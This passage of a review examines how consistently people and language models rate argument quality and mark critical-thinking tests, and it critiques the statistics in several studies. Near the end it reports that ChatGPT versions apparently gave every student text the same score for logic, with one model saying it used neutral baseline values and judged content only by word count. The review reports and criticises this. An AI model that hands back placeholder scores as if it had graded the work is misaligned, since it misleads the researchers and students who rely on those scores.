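Two law graduates did little better in Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). The study used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four language models argued each side. The graduates then read pairs of arguments for the same side of the same case and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge.

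The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, with a kappa of 0.116. Two people tossing coins would match on about 90 pairs, and on 100 or more about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the graduates agreed more often than they would by chance.

Suttle and Lillis take the low agreement as a sign of how difficult and subjective the comparison is. The material probably contributed too, since all four models argued for the same side from the same facts, and many pairs may have been close in quality. The graduates also had to imagine a judge. One might picture a judge who follows the wording of a statute, and the other a judge who cares more about its purpose. They could then choose different arguments even if they agreed about how well each one supports its conclusion.

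They may also have given weight to different parts of a text, since each contained several arguments. In another part of the study, two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 of the texts and got the same number only once, because one divided the texts more finely. When they classified each text's main argument as one from wording, purpose, precedent or the wider legal system, their agreement had a kappa of 0.42. Two people who disagree about a text's main argument may compare different arguments when choosing between the same two texts.

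The two graduates agreed somewhat when their choices were totalled for each model. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, in 66% and 59% of the comparisons that included them. But one graduate's choices ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 second of the four models and the other's ranked it last, even though each graduate compared its arguments with others 90 times.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

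When raters choose the better of two debate posts or legal arguments, no later outcome shows whether they were right. Forecasts allow a partial check, because the predicted event either happens or doesn't. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for political and economic events and often wrote a rationale, a short explanation of their reasoning.

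In the last season, other forecasters who had worked on the same questions rated the usefulness of these rationales from 1 to 5. The scale referred to a checklist of forecasting advice, such as comparing the event with similar past cases and identifying the key players. Karvetski and colleagues measured agreement for 850 pairs of raters who had both scored at least 100 of the same rationales. Kappa averaged 0.24, and the correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.33. When the researchers grouped the scores into two categories, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, kappa fell to 0.12, with raw agreement of 68.6%.

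This question is closer to cogency than the one about persuading a judge, because the checklist concerns reasoning. But the raters saw only the rationale, not the probability it was meant to support, and a rationale that justifies a forecast of 60% may not justify one of 95%. The raters could therefore judge whether a forecaster had considered the right kind of evidence, but not whether it was enough to justify the forecast.

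Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They compared each forecast's score with the score of the median of other people's recent forecasts. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of 0.8, the median is 0.6, and the event happens. The forecaster's score is 0.04 and the median's is 0.16, so the forecaster did better by 0.12.

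A rationale's average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. Luck is one reason, since an event with a well-justified forecast of 70% should still fail to happen three times in ten. Luck matters less over many forecasts. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales each, average rating correlated at 0.40 with accuracy.

Disagreement between raters explains little of the weak link for single forecasts. Each rationale had about 11 ratings on average. If 0.33 is the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.84 for the average of 11 ratings.

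Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score the rationales for patterns such as statistical reasoning, reliance on facts and extreme confidence, to find out what the raters were rewarding. Average ratings correlated at 0.64 with reliance on facts and at 0.62 with length, measured as the square root of the number of words. Length barely correlated with accuracy (−0.03). These raters shared a preference for longer texts, as Stab and Gurevych suspected of their own raters. In Gretz and colleagues' collection of IBM arguments, which could not exceed 210 characters, length correlated with the scores at only about 0.2.

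Fact-based rationales did tend to accompany better forecasts. But when the researchers put all the patterns and length into one regression, reliance on facts had a fairly large weight in predicting ratings and little in predicting accuracy. Extreme confidence had almost no weight in predicting ratings but the largest of any feature in predicting accuracy, and it predicted worse forecasts. The raters may have missed some of this overconfidence because they could not see the probabilities, whereas the language model scored each rationale together with its forecast.

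The raters mostly favoured features that went with accuracy, but gave them the wrong relative weights. Features that correlated more highly with ratings also tended to correlate more highly with accuracy (r = 0.45 across features), but the weights in the two regressions correlated at only 0.06. A composite score that Karvetski and colleagues fitted to accuracy in earlier seasons correlated at 0.23 with accuracy in this one, so luck alone does not explain why the ratings correlated with it at only 0.07. The comparison favours the composite, though, because it was designed to predict accuracy, while the raters were judging usefulness.

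Ratings did better in a second forecasting study, in which participants judged how helpful each rationale was for revising their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, the average rating correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the 0.16 for the composite score. The researchers had not refitted the composite score to the new data. The second study used different forecasters, questions and measures of accuracy, so the change in what raters judged is only one possible reason for the improvement.

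## Marking critical-thinking tests

In critical-thinking tests, students assess arguments or write their own. Some tests require an essay, which a person marks. Others are multiple-choice, and a computer checks the answers against a key.

When students critique an argument in a written test, markers have to assess the argument as well as the answers. Suppose students must say what is wrong with an argument that tourism harms natural habitats in destination countries, which gives the Great Barrier Reef as its only evidence. One student writes, "Nobody has shown that tourists caused the damage." Two markers may disagree about whether the student has explained this objection well enough, or about whether it is a fair objection. The Foundation for Critical Thinking, which offers an essay test of this kind, warns that consistent marking takes considerable skill at identifying the elements of an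 author's reasoning. A multiple-choice test needs no markers, but whoever writes the answer key still has to decide what is wrong with the argument.

### The Ennis-Weir essay test

In the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test (1985), students read a fictional letter to an editor and write an argument in reply. *Supplement to the Test/Manual Entitled the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test* (Ennis, 2005), by one of the test's creators, collects results from 24 studies that used the test, ten of which measured agreement between markers.

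| Students | Answers marked twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| College, course in informal logic | 27 | 0.86 |
| College, course in argumentative writing | 25 | 0.90 |
| College, course in critical thinking and writing | 101 | 0.93 |
| College, course in psychology | 48 | 0.74 |
| College, course in history | 52 | 0.98 before, 0.99 after |
| College, Malay speakers | 60 | 0.91 before, 0.92 after |
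| Junior college, Asian learners of English | 36 | 0.72 |
| Eighth grade, gifted | 28 | 0.82 |
| Eighth grade, above average | 93 | 0.97 |
| Elementary school, mixed ability | 49 | 0.58 before, 0.61 after |

These figures are far higher than those for the cogency of debate posts, but Ennis's table does not show which coefficient each study used or what training its markers had. If the figures are correlations, they do not reflect whether some markers were stricter than others.

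In the elementary-school study, the researcher said the markers had been very generous. Ennis takes this and the low agreement as a sign that the pupils were too young for the test. A narrow range of scores would also lower the agreement figure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the pupils' scores varied more (a standard deviation of 4.2 to 4.8 points) than those of the informal logic students (4.0), whose markers reached 0.86.

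Even fairly high agreement between markers can leave a single student's score uncertain. In the psychology course, agreement was 0.74 and scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. If 0.74 is the reliability of one marker, that marker's scores would typically be off by about 3.1 points (6.1 × √0.26). The class improved by an average of 1.8 points over the course, so a teacher could not tell from one marker's scores whether a particular student had improved by that much. For the average of all 24 students, the error falls to about 0.6 points, if the marker is equally strict before and after.

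### The Collegiate Learning Assessment

The Collegiate Learning Assessment, now called CLA+, gives college students an hour to recommend a decision using a set of documents such as reports, data tables and emails. Two markers, or one marker and a computer program, score each answer from 1 to 6 on three scales: analysis and problem solving, writing effectiveness, and writing mechanics. The test's publisher, the Council for Aid to Education (2025), reports these averages:

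| Who scored the answer | Same score | Same or one point apart | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 61.6% | 99.0% | 0.84 |
| One person and the program | 64.9% | 97.5% | 0.81 |

The program uses latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compares texts by their patterns of word use.

Two people gave different scores more than a third of the time, but nearly always by a single point, which weighted kappa penalizes only slightly. If the weights were based on squared distance and the scores were roughly bell-shaped, unweighted kappa for the same pairs would be only about 0.5. The averages also combine the three scales, so they don't show whether markers agreed as well about analysis as about grammar.

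The publisher gives a separate reliability of 0.92 for this part of the test. That figure is Cronbach's alpha, which here measures whether students who do well on one of the three scales also do well on the others. A halo effect would raise it. Ennis objects to using Cronbach's alpha for his own test because critical thinking has several dimensions, and a student may be good at one and bad at another.

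High agreement between markers also doesn't show that they reward good reasoning. Possin (2013), in *A Serious Flaw in the Collegiate Learning Assessment [CLA] Test*, argued that the earlier version of the test might be a good measure of critical thinking, but that its scorers were making it invalid.

### A rubric for argumentative essays

*An Initial Development of an Analytic Rubric for Assessing Critical Thinking* (Nakkaew and Adunyarittigun, 2019) presents a rubric for essays by Thai college students learning English. Markers place each essay at one of four levels on six aspects: introduction, reasons and evidence, counter-arguments and their refutation, conclusion, organisation, and language. Three experienced instructors each trained separately with one of the researchers on six practice essays. The instructors and that researcher then independently marked 20 essays of 600 to 700 words.

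The intraclass correlation for the total score was 0.70. The researchers also calculated Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several markers rank the same essays. It runs from 0 to 1, but four markers who ranked essays at random would average 0.25. W was 0.5 for the total score and 0.3 for reasons and evidence.

With four markers, a W of 0.5 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.33 between any two of them, which is much too low if 0.70 is the reliability of a single marker. But if each marker has a reliability of 0.37, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.70. The reported 0.70 is therefore probably the reliability of the four markers' average, and a teacher marking alone with this rubric should expect a reliability closer to 0.37.

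The corresponding correlation between two markers is only about 0.07 for reasons and evidence, the aspect closest to cogency. Nakkaew and Adunyarittigun attribute this to the separate training sessions, in which the instructors could not discuss the criteria with one another. But the instructors trained separately for all six aspects, and W was 0.4 to 0.5 on the other five.

The descriptions of the levels may partly explain this. An essay can be "fair" on reasons and evidence if it has one strong reason with unclear evidence, two or three relevant reasons without evidence, or as many good reasons as poor ones. Markers have to judge the quality of the reasons before they can count them. With only 20 essays, though, some of the difference between aspects could be due to chance.

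### Marking against a list

A scoring guide can remove much of this judgment by listing the points an answer should contain. In *Measuring production and comprehension of written arguments in upper-elementary grades*, Reznitskaya and Wilkinson (2019) used both approaches with 504 fifth-graders in Ohio and New Jersey.

In one task, the pupils wrote an essay about whether a boy should report a classmate who had cheated in a race. Markers gave it 0 to 3 points each for clarity, support for the chosen position, and treatment of the other side. In the other task, the pupils read a short text in which two characters argue about zoos, and listed each side's position and reasons. The scoring guide for this task contained every position, reason and supporting detail in the text. A pupil earned one point for writing that zoos protect rare animals, and another for adding that breeding in zoos had saved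 mountain gorillas from extinction.

| | Essay | List of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| What the marker decides | How clear and well supported is this? | Is this point in the pupil's answer? |
| Practice before marking | Seven sets of six answers | Three sets of six answers |
| Correlation between two markers' totals | 0.87 in Ohio, 0.76 in New Jersey | 0.97 |

Markers agreed better on the lists than on the essays, after less than half as much practice. For the lists, they had to decide whether a pupil's words meant the same as an entry in the guide, but not whether protecting rare animals is a good reason to keep them in zoos. The list scores were also more spread out, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points against about 1.5 for the essays, which makes a high correlation more likely.

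A guide can list flaws in the same way. For the Great Barrier Reef argument, it might give one point for noticing that the conclusion covers many countries and another for saying that one reef is too little evidence. The student who objected that nobody had shown tourists were the cause would then get nothing, unless the guide allowed credit for other good objections. Two markers would agree on that zero even if they disagreed about whether the objection was good, because whoever wrote the guide had already decided which objections earn points.

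Counting parts of an argument has a similar drawback. Reznitskaya and Wilkinson describe how other researchers showed that a badly flawed argument against vaccination could score highly because it had all the expected parts. To reduce this risk, Reznitskaya and Wilkinson gave their essay markers a list of relevant and acceptable reasons for each side.

### Six subskills, marked by people and by models

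In *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2026) divided critical thinking into six subskills. People marked each subskill at one of five levels, from "not applicable" to "exemplifying", in essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The researchers then tested language models on the same essays.

Four doctoral students in educational psychology trained for 90 minutes, marked ten essays, discussed their disagreements for an hour, and marked ten new ones. The researchers required an alpha of 0.6 on the new essays, not the more usual 0.8. Three more graduate students then trained until their marks matched the first group's. The last column of the table shows how well the best language model, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the human marks. The researchers had fine-tuned this small model, or trained it further, on some of the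 marked essays.

| Subskill | First four markers, alpha | Second group with first, weighted kappa | Best model with people, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several sources | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.740 |
| Evaluating the strength of evidence | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.234 |
| Using counter-arguments | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.315 |
| Relying on facts over opinions | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.555 |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.382 |
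| Avoiding fallacies | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.411 |

The perfect alpha for combining sources comes from only ten essays, and the judgment was usually simple. An essay with no citations got the lowest level, and an essay with one source got the next. Of all the essays people marked, 91% got one of these two levels. The first group of markers did worst on facts and opinions, which Peczuh and colleagues attribute to the markers not having the articles that some students had written about. Without an article, a marker often can't tell whether a statement is a fact. The second group of markers didn't have the articles either but reached 0.82, perhaps because they used the final version of the rubric.

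After training, the seven markers divided 500 essays among themselves, so each essay was marked by only one person. The model had to match these marks, so any inconsistency between markers limits how well even an ideal model could match them.

The fine-tuned model reached an alpha of 0.606 across all six subskills combined. Peczuh and colleagues emphasise that it was the only model to pass the threshold they had set for people. But they had applied that threshold to each subskill separately, and the model passed it on only one.

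The combined figure is higher than five of the six separate ones because typical levels differ between subskills. For example, most essays got the lowest level for combining sources and a middle or high level for avoiding fallacies. A program could learn these patterns without judging any particular essay. Based on the counts that Peczuh and colleagues report, giving every essay the median level for each subskill would produce a combined alpha of about 0.45 to 0.48. GPT-5, which they tested without fine-tuning, reached 0.487 with only the rubric and 0.542 with marked examples as well. However, with only the rubric, it matched the human level 54% of the time, whereas the median rule would match it 44% of the time.

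The fine-tuned model did worst at marking strength of evidence, the subskill closest to sufficiency. It mostly gave the middle level, "emerging", which people had given to 73% of the essays, so it matched the human mark 77% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.234.

*Scoring Students' Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), from the business school association AACSB, suggests that rubrics that produce inconsistent AI scores often produce inconsistent human scores too. Experienced markers may develop an informal understanding of an ambiguous criterion, so nobody notices the ambiguity until a program has to apply the criterion. The results for the six subskills give this idea limited support. Agreement was highest on combining sources for both people and the model, but agreement on facts and opinions was lowest for people and second highest for the model.

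### Who decides the right answer

In the inference section of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, a widely used multiple-choice test, students read a short passage that they must take as true. For each question, they decide whether a single inference is true, probably true, probably false, false, or left open by the passage.

The philosopher Trudy Govier examined one form of this test in the 1980s and found 11 of its 80 keyed answers questionable. In that analysis, reissued as *Critical Thinking about Critical Thinking Tests* (Govier, 2018), she discusses a passage in which the president of a chamber of commerce demands that labour unions "now accept their full share of responsibility" for civic improvement and join the chamber. The unions join, and their representatives help the chamber reach its goals.

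| Statement | Key | Govier's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The president indicated that the unions had not yet accepted their full responsibility | True | Probably true |
| Some members came to feel that the president had been unwise to ask the unions to join | Left open | Probably false |

Govier objects that the key requires students to treat a strong suggestion as proof in one question and to disregard strong evidence in the next. In the first, the president's demand strongly suggests that the unions had not been doing their share, but does not strictly imply it. In the second, the chamber's success makes regret among its members unlikely, but does not rule it out. A student who applied the same standard to both questions, whether strict or lenient, would lose a mark.

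In another section, students judge whether arguments are strong or weak. Under its instructions, a strong argument must be important and directly related to the question, which covers relevance but omits sufficiency. One argument is that schools should excuse pupils for religious instruction during school hours because such instruction would help overcome moral weakness. The answer key lists this as strong. Govier objects that it may be a strong reason for religious instruction, but not for holding it during school hours. The key's answer fits the printed instructions, but a student who judges sufficiency would agree with Govier.

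In 1983, Ennis checked the answer key to one of his multiple-choice tests, the Cornell Critical Thinking Test Level Z, by asking teachers of formal and informal logic to take it. According to Govier, agreement was about 85% on the questions about inductive reasoning, and lower on such questions in the easier version of the test.

An average of 85% agreement with the answer key can come from very different patterns. Level Z has a section of 13 questions on whether new information supports a conclusion. The average would be about 85% if the experts all gave the keyed answer on nine questions and split evenly on the other four, which would leave those four with no defensible key. It would also be about 85% if one expert in seven disagreed with the key on every question. The key would then have strong support throughout, and the dissent may be mostly carelessness.

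Govier reports that the 1985 version of the test, published after the survey, was very similar to the one the experts had taken, apparently because the testers saw no serious flaws in their own answers. She had taken part in the survey and objected to the wording of a section on believability, without effect. She adds that the more advanced respondents were relative to a test's level, the more often they disputed its answer key, which suggests that very able students may lose marks for well-reasoned answers.

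Govier still had doubts about 7 of the 52 questions in the 1985 version. In one, 22 ducklings eat a regular diet and 22 others also eat cabbage worms. After a week, 17 of the worm-fed ducklings are dead, compared with one of the others. Students then learn that the worm-fed ducklings had more sunlight, and that nobody knows whether this affects their health. According to the answer key, this information counts against the conclusion that the worms are poisonous, because sunlight might explain the difference. A student who believes that sunlight is healthy could reasonably answer that the information makes no difference, or even strengthens the conclusion, since the worm-fed ducklings died despite the extra sunlight.

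Govier concludes that a 15% difference between two students' scores might reflect only how closely each shares the test writers' assumptions. That is close to the worst case, since the disputed questions make up about 14% of each test, and one student would have to match the key on all of them and the other on none. Her count is also one philosopher's judgment, and she expects other analysts to pick out different questions. Her broader point does not depend on the exact number. Test writers who drop every contestable question will also drop much of what matters in real arguments, such as weighing reasons for and against, but the more of it they include, the more answers experts will disagree about.

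### McPeck and Ennis

The philosopher John McPeck attacked critical-thinking tests in his 1981 book *Critical Thinking and Education* and later debated them with Ennis at a symposium on informal logic. Govier recalls that the audience considered the debate a draw.

McPeck's criticisms of the Watson-Glaser test included its wording. Students must regard each argument as "true", although only statements can be true, and must read "should" as a question about the general welfare of the people of the United States. Ennis defended the loose wording, saying that the test is for people without philosophical training. Govier replied that other tests, including Ennis's own, are clear to such people without it. The definition of "should" also settles a question of value by instruction, which makes the answer key easier to defend but penalises students who think the welfare of people elsewhere counts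 too.

McPeck and Ennis also disagreed about whether there is a general ability for such tests to measure. McPeck held that thinking critically about a subject depends on knowing that subject, while Ennis held that some of the abilities carry over between subjects. Peczuh and colleagues still describe this as an open question.

Test scores fit a middle position. In Reznitskaya and Wilkinson's study, pupils' essay scores correlated at only 0.30–0.33 with their scores for listing the reasons about zoos. The written and multiple-choice parts of CLA+, which are supposed to measure the same skills, correlate at 0.40–0.50. Correcting for the publisher's reported reliabilities raises this to about 0.47–0.59, so unreliable scores are not the main reason the correlation is low. But the two parts differ in format as well as subject matter, and someone may reason well without writing well.

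The dispute affects who should write the answer key. If McPeck is right, a person who raises ducks can judge better than a logic teacher whether the extra sunlight matters, and agreement among logic teachers is weak support for the keyed answer. A defender of general tests can reply that students are told the effect of sunlight is unknown, and are asked only whether an uncontrolled difference between two groups weakens a conclusion about them. On that reading, a logic teacher is the right expert, but students have to ignore what most people believe about sunlight and health.

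## Language models as raters

The best model in Peczuh and colleagues' study was trained on essays that people had already marked. Researchers can also skip this training and give a language model roughly the instructions they would give a human rater.

### From prompt to score

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had models rate the Dagstuhl debate posts. Each prompt, the text given to the model, had five parts: the issue (such as "Is TV better than books?"), the side taken, the post, the definition of one quality dimension, and a question. The question offered the corpus's three scores and a question mark for "cannot judge". The model returned a score and, in some versions, a reason. Rating 304 posts once on each of 15 dimensions takes 4,560 prompts.

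Other researchers request more or fewer judgments per prompt. Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh (2025), in *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, requested four scores in a single prompt and told the model not to explain them. Ocampo and colleagues showed the model two arguments and accepted only "A", "B" or "Tie" as an answer.

A model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so researchers usually run each prompt several times. Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh averaged the scores from three runs. Ocampo and colleagues took the majority answer and recorded a tie if all three answers differed. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues treated each run as a separate rater.

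Combining a model's ratings from several runs reduces random variation, but it does not remove a bias that appears in every run, such as a preference for long arguments. Averaging people's scores has the same limitation.

### Four kinds of agreement

A statement that a model "agrees well" can refer to any of four comparisons, each with its own human counterpart.

| Comparison | Human counterpart |
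|---|---|
| Two runs of the same model | One person rating the same arguments twice |
| Two different models | Two people |
| A model and one person | Two people |
| A model and the average of several people | One person and the average of several others |

Researchers often measure how well a model's ratings agree with the average of several people's ratings, then compare that with how well two people agree with each other. This favours the model, because almost any rater agrees better with an average than with an individual.

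In the earlier example, the judgment that all raters share has a variance of 1 and each person's own deviation has a variance of 2, so two people's scores correlate at 0.33. Suppose a model is a slightly worse rater than a person, with a deviation of variance 3, and all the deviations are independent.

| Correlation with | One person | Average of 3 people | Average of 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
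| Another person | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| The model | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The model does worse than a person in every column, but a researcher who compares its 0.46 with the 0.33 between two people will wrongly conclude that it does better.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found the same effect in real ratings. Three people and five models scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, rather than arguments. Two people's scores for whether an answer met the requirements of the task correlated at 0.474. The models' scores correlated at 0.418 with one person's, which is below the human figure, and at 0.519 with the average of all three people's, which is above it.

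Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one of three human raters and compare both that person and the model with the average of the other two. The correlations are about 0.55 for the person and 0.49 for the models, converted from the angles the paper reports.

### An early test on fifteen dimensions

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared two models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, with the three Dagstuhl experts and with students. The students worked from simpler definitions. For local acceptability, for example, they judged whether an argument's reasons "could be true". The table shows alpha within each group. For the models, it covers the setup in which they used the experts' definitions and gave no reasons for their ratings.

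| Dimension | Three experts | Three students | GPT-3.5, three runs | PaLM 2, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Local acceptability | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Local relevance | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues conclude that the models rate more consistently than people do, but their comparison sets agreement between different people against agreement between runs of the same model. A program that scored posts by word count would reach an alpha of 1 across repeated runs, because its scores would never change. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that several runs of a model can stand in for several raters.

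The students' figures are also higher than a random choice of students would give, because when a post had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed best. This selection may explain why Romberg and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.23 for students' cogency ratings of the same corpus.

To compare models with people, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used only the posts on which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. The experts were unanimous on 113 of the 304 posts for local sufficiency, but on only 53 for appropriateness. PaLM 2 did best on appropriateness and global relevance, with an alpha of 0.71 on each. These figures exclude the posts that divided people, which are probably harder to rate. PaLM 2 also returned no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content rules blocked posts on subjects such as pornography.

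GPT-3.5 and the experts disagreed more than they would have by chance on both local and global sufficiency. A difference in strictness may be enough to explain this. The experts gave most posts a 1 on these two dimensions, whereas GPT-3.5 mostly gave a 2 when given the experts' definitions and tended towards 3 when given the students' definitions.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recommend models as additional raters, because adding five runs of PaLM 2 to the three experts raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. However, alpha can rise even if the model doesn't agree well with the experts, because alpha is roughly the average agreement over all pairs of raters, and each run after the first adds pairs that compare PaLM 2 with itself. The calculated column below assumes an agreement of 0.40 between experts, 0.78 between runs of PaLM 2 (the reported figure when it had the experts' definitions and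 gave reasons), and 0.34 between an expert and a run (chosen to fit the result for one added run).

| Runs added | Expert–expert pairs | Expert–model pairs | Model–model pairs | Calculated alpha | Reported alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
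| 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the first added run is free of this problem, and it lowered alpha. PaLM 2 therefore seems to have agreed with the experts a little less than they agreed with one another. That is a respectable result for a 2023 model, but these figures pool all 15 dimensions, which raises them. The experts' alpha is 0.40 when pooled but averages 0.30 when calculated for each dimension separately.

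### Consistency and closeness to people

Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh found that a model can be very consistent and still differ from people. They used 2,184 arguments from conference calls in which Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft discussed their results with analysts, and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 score each one for strength, specificity, persuasiveness and objectivity. Strength is the closest of these to sufficiency. An argument scores 0 for strength if, for example, its claim rests on one doubtful premise, and it needs at least two supporting premises to score 1. The table gives results for strength at the models' default temperature and at a lower one.

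| Model | Agreement between runs (kappa), default | At 0.3 | Same score as people, default | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 65% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.90 | 51% | 51% |

Lowering the temperature made every model more consistent but brought the scores little or no closer to people's. Over all four qualities, Llama 3.1 was the least consistent model but matched people's scores most often, 64% of the time at the lower temperature compared with 54% for GPT-4o. These percentages don't correct for chance, so they don't show how much better the models did than a program that always gives the most common score.

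### Ranking arguments from a model's choices

Ocampo and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce the rankings that Gienapp and colleagues had built from crowd workers' choices. They had twelve freely downloadable models compare the same 13,952 pairs of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into rankings. They tried three kinds of prompt with each model: a plain one, one with three worked examples from the same topic, and one that listed finer criteria to consider before answering. For logical quality, these criteria were acceptability, relevance and sufficiency.

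Llama-70B with examples agreed most closely with the workers. The paper reports a kappa of 0.493 between its choices and theirs, and calls this moderate agreement. But the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.41 to 0.44 to a program that always answers "A", and 0.29 to one that answers at random. Cohen's kappa should be 0 for the program that always answers "A" and about 0 for the random one. The reported values imply that raters would match by chance only about 7% of the time, which is far too low for three possible answers.

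Raw agreement is easier to interpret. On logical quality, Llama-70B chose the same answer as the worker on 53.0% of pairs, while always answering "A" would have matched on 48.3%. If the model used the three answers about as often as the workers did, they would agree by chance on about 40% of pairs, and ordinary kappa would be about 0.2.

The model and the workers agreed more on rankings than on individual choices. Averaged over the three qualities, the model's ranking correlated with the workers' at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation. Each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons per quality, so these correlations are closer to measuring agreement with an average of people, and much of the noise in single choices cancels out. Always answering "A" produced correlations of only 0.08 to 0.12, so Llama-70B was responding to something in the arguments that the workers also valued.

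Ocampo and colleagues conclude that the models do not yet reach human-level performance. However, only one worker judged each pair, so the human level, meaning how often a second worker would agree with the first, is unknown. If workers would agree on 55% of pairs, Llama-70B predicts a worker's choice almost as well as another worker would, but if they would agree on 75%, it does much worse.

Listing the finer criteria raised the rank correlation with people from 0.44 to 0.47 for Llama-70B but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.06 for the much smaller Llama-8B. Llama-70B did about equally well on all three qualities, which Ocampo and colleagues take to mean that the three are similarly difficult. The model's choices may instead have reflected one general impression. The researchers point out that the prompt did not tell models to ignore the other two qualities when judging one.

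They also report that the models' answers were stable, with different labels in at most 7.75% of cases across three runs. That figure counts only pairs that received all three possible answers, "A", "B" and "Tie", one in each run. It comes from Mistral-22B with examples, which gave the same answer in all three runs on just 35% of pairs.

Most of the other models were far more stable, perhaps suspiciously so. In 17 of the 36 combinations of model and prompt, all three runs gave identical answers on every pair for every quality, although the temperature was high enough for some variation on close pairs. The averages and standard deviations for Olmo2-32B with examples imply that it repeated every answer on two of the qualities and changed 57% of its answers on the third. A technical difference between the runs, such as in their random seeds, would explain this pattern better than ordinary variation.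 If so, the identical answers are weak evidence of how stable the models are.

### Scores for students' counterarguments

The students in Adewumi and colleagues' study first had a language model argue for one of four claims, such as that humans are born with an innate capacity for language. They then wrote at least 300 words against that argument. One of the six qualities that the raters scored from 1 to 5 was whether a text's statements were "logically constructed". These are the average scores for that quality over the 35 texts:

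| Rater | Average score for logic |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.31 |
| First fellow student | 4.34 |
| Second fellow student | 4.29 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Flagship | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Instant | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.1 Instant | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 4.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.89 |

Each of the three versions of ChatGPT apparently gave all 35 texts the same score for logic, since its average is a whole number and is the same in the two topics that the paper reports separately. If so, none of the versions distinguished good reasoning from bad, however close its score was to the teacher's average.

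A comment from ChatGPT 5.2 Instant supports this reading. According to the comment, qualities such as logic "require human judgment", the model had given them neutral baseline values, and it had scored content by checking whether a text had more than 300 words. The researchers had given ChatGPT all the texts in one compressed folder and asked for a spreadsheet of scores, which may have encouraged this shortcut. The prompt also defined sufficient content as at least 300 words, whereas the instructions to fellow students gave no number for this quality. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant gave an average content score of 4.83, about a point higher than the teacher's.

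Other models made errors on individual texts. One text had 317 words and no references. Gemini gave it 2 for content, with a comment that it was too short. Llama 4 gave it 4 for references, while the teacher gave it 1.

Adewumi and colleagues conclude that models can successfully assess students' written work at scale. Their agreement coefficients only weakly support this, because the coefficients seem to compare average scores and three of the models apparently did not distinguish between the texts on logic. The other three may have ranked the texts much as the teacher did while giving higher scores, but average scores cannot show whether they did.

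### Models that agree with one another

Language models can share mistakes because they may have learned from much the same text and received similar training. A researcher who takes their agreement on an argument's score as a sign that the score is right may therefore be misled. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by measuring agreement between people, between models, and between models and people on the same 1,182 answers.

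| What the raters judged | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer meets the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contains made-up content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the last two questions, which the paper treats as subjective, models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. On the first question, which raters could check against the task, agreement between a model and a person was 88% of that between two people.

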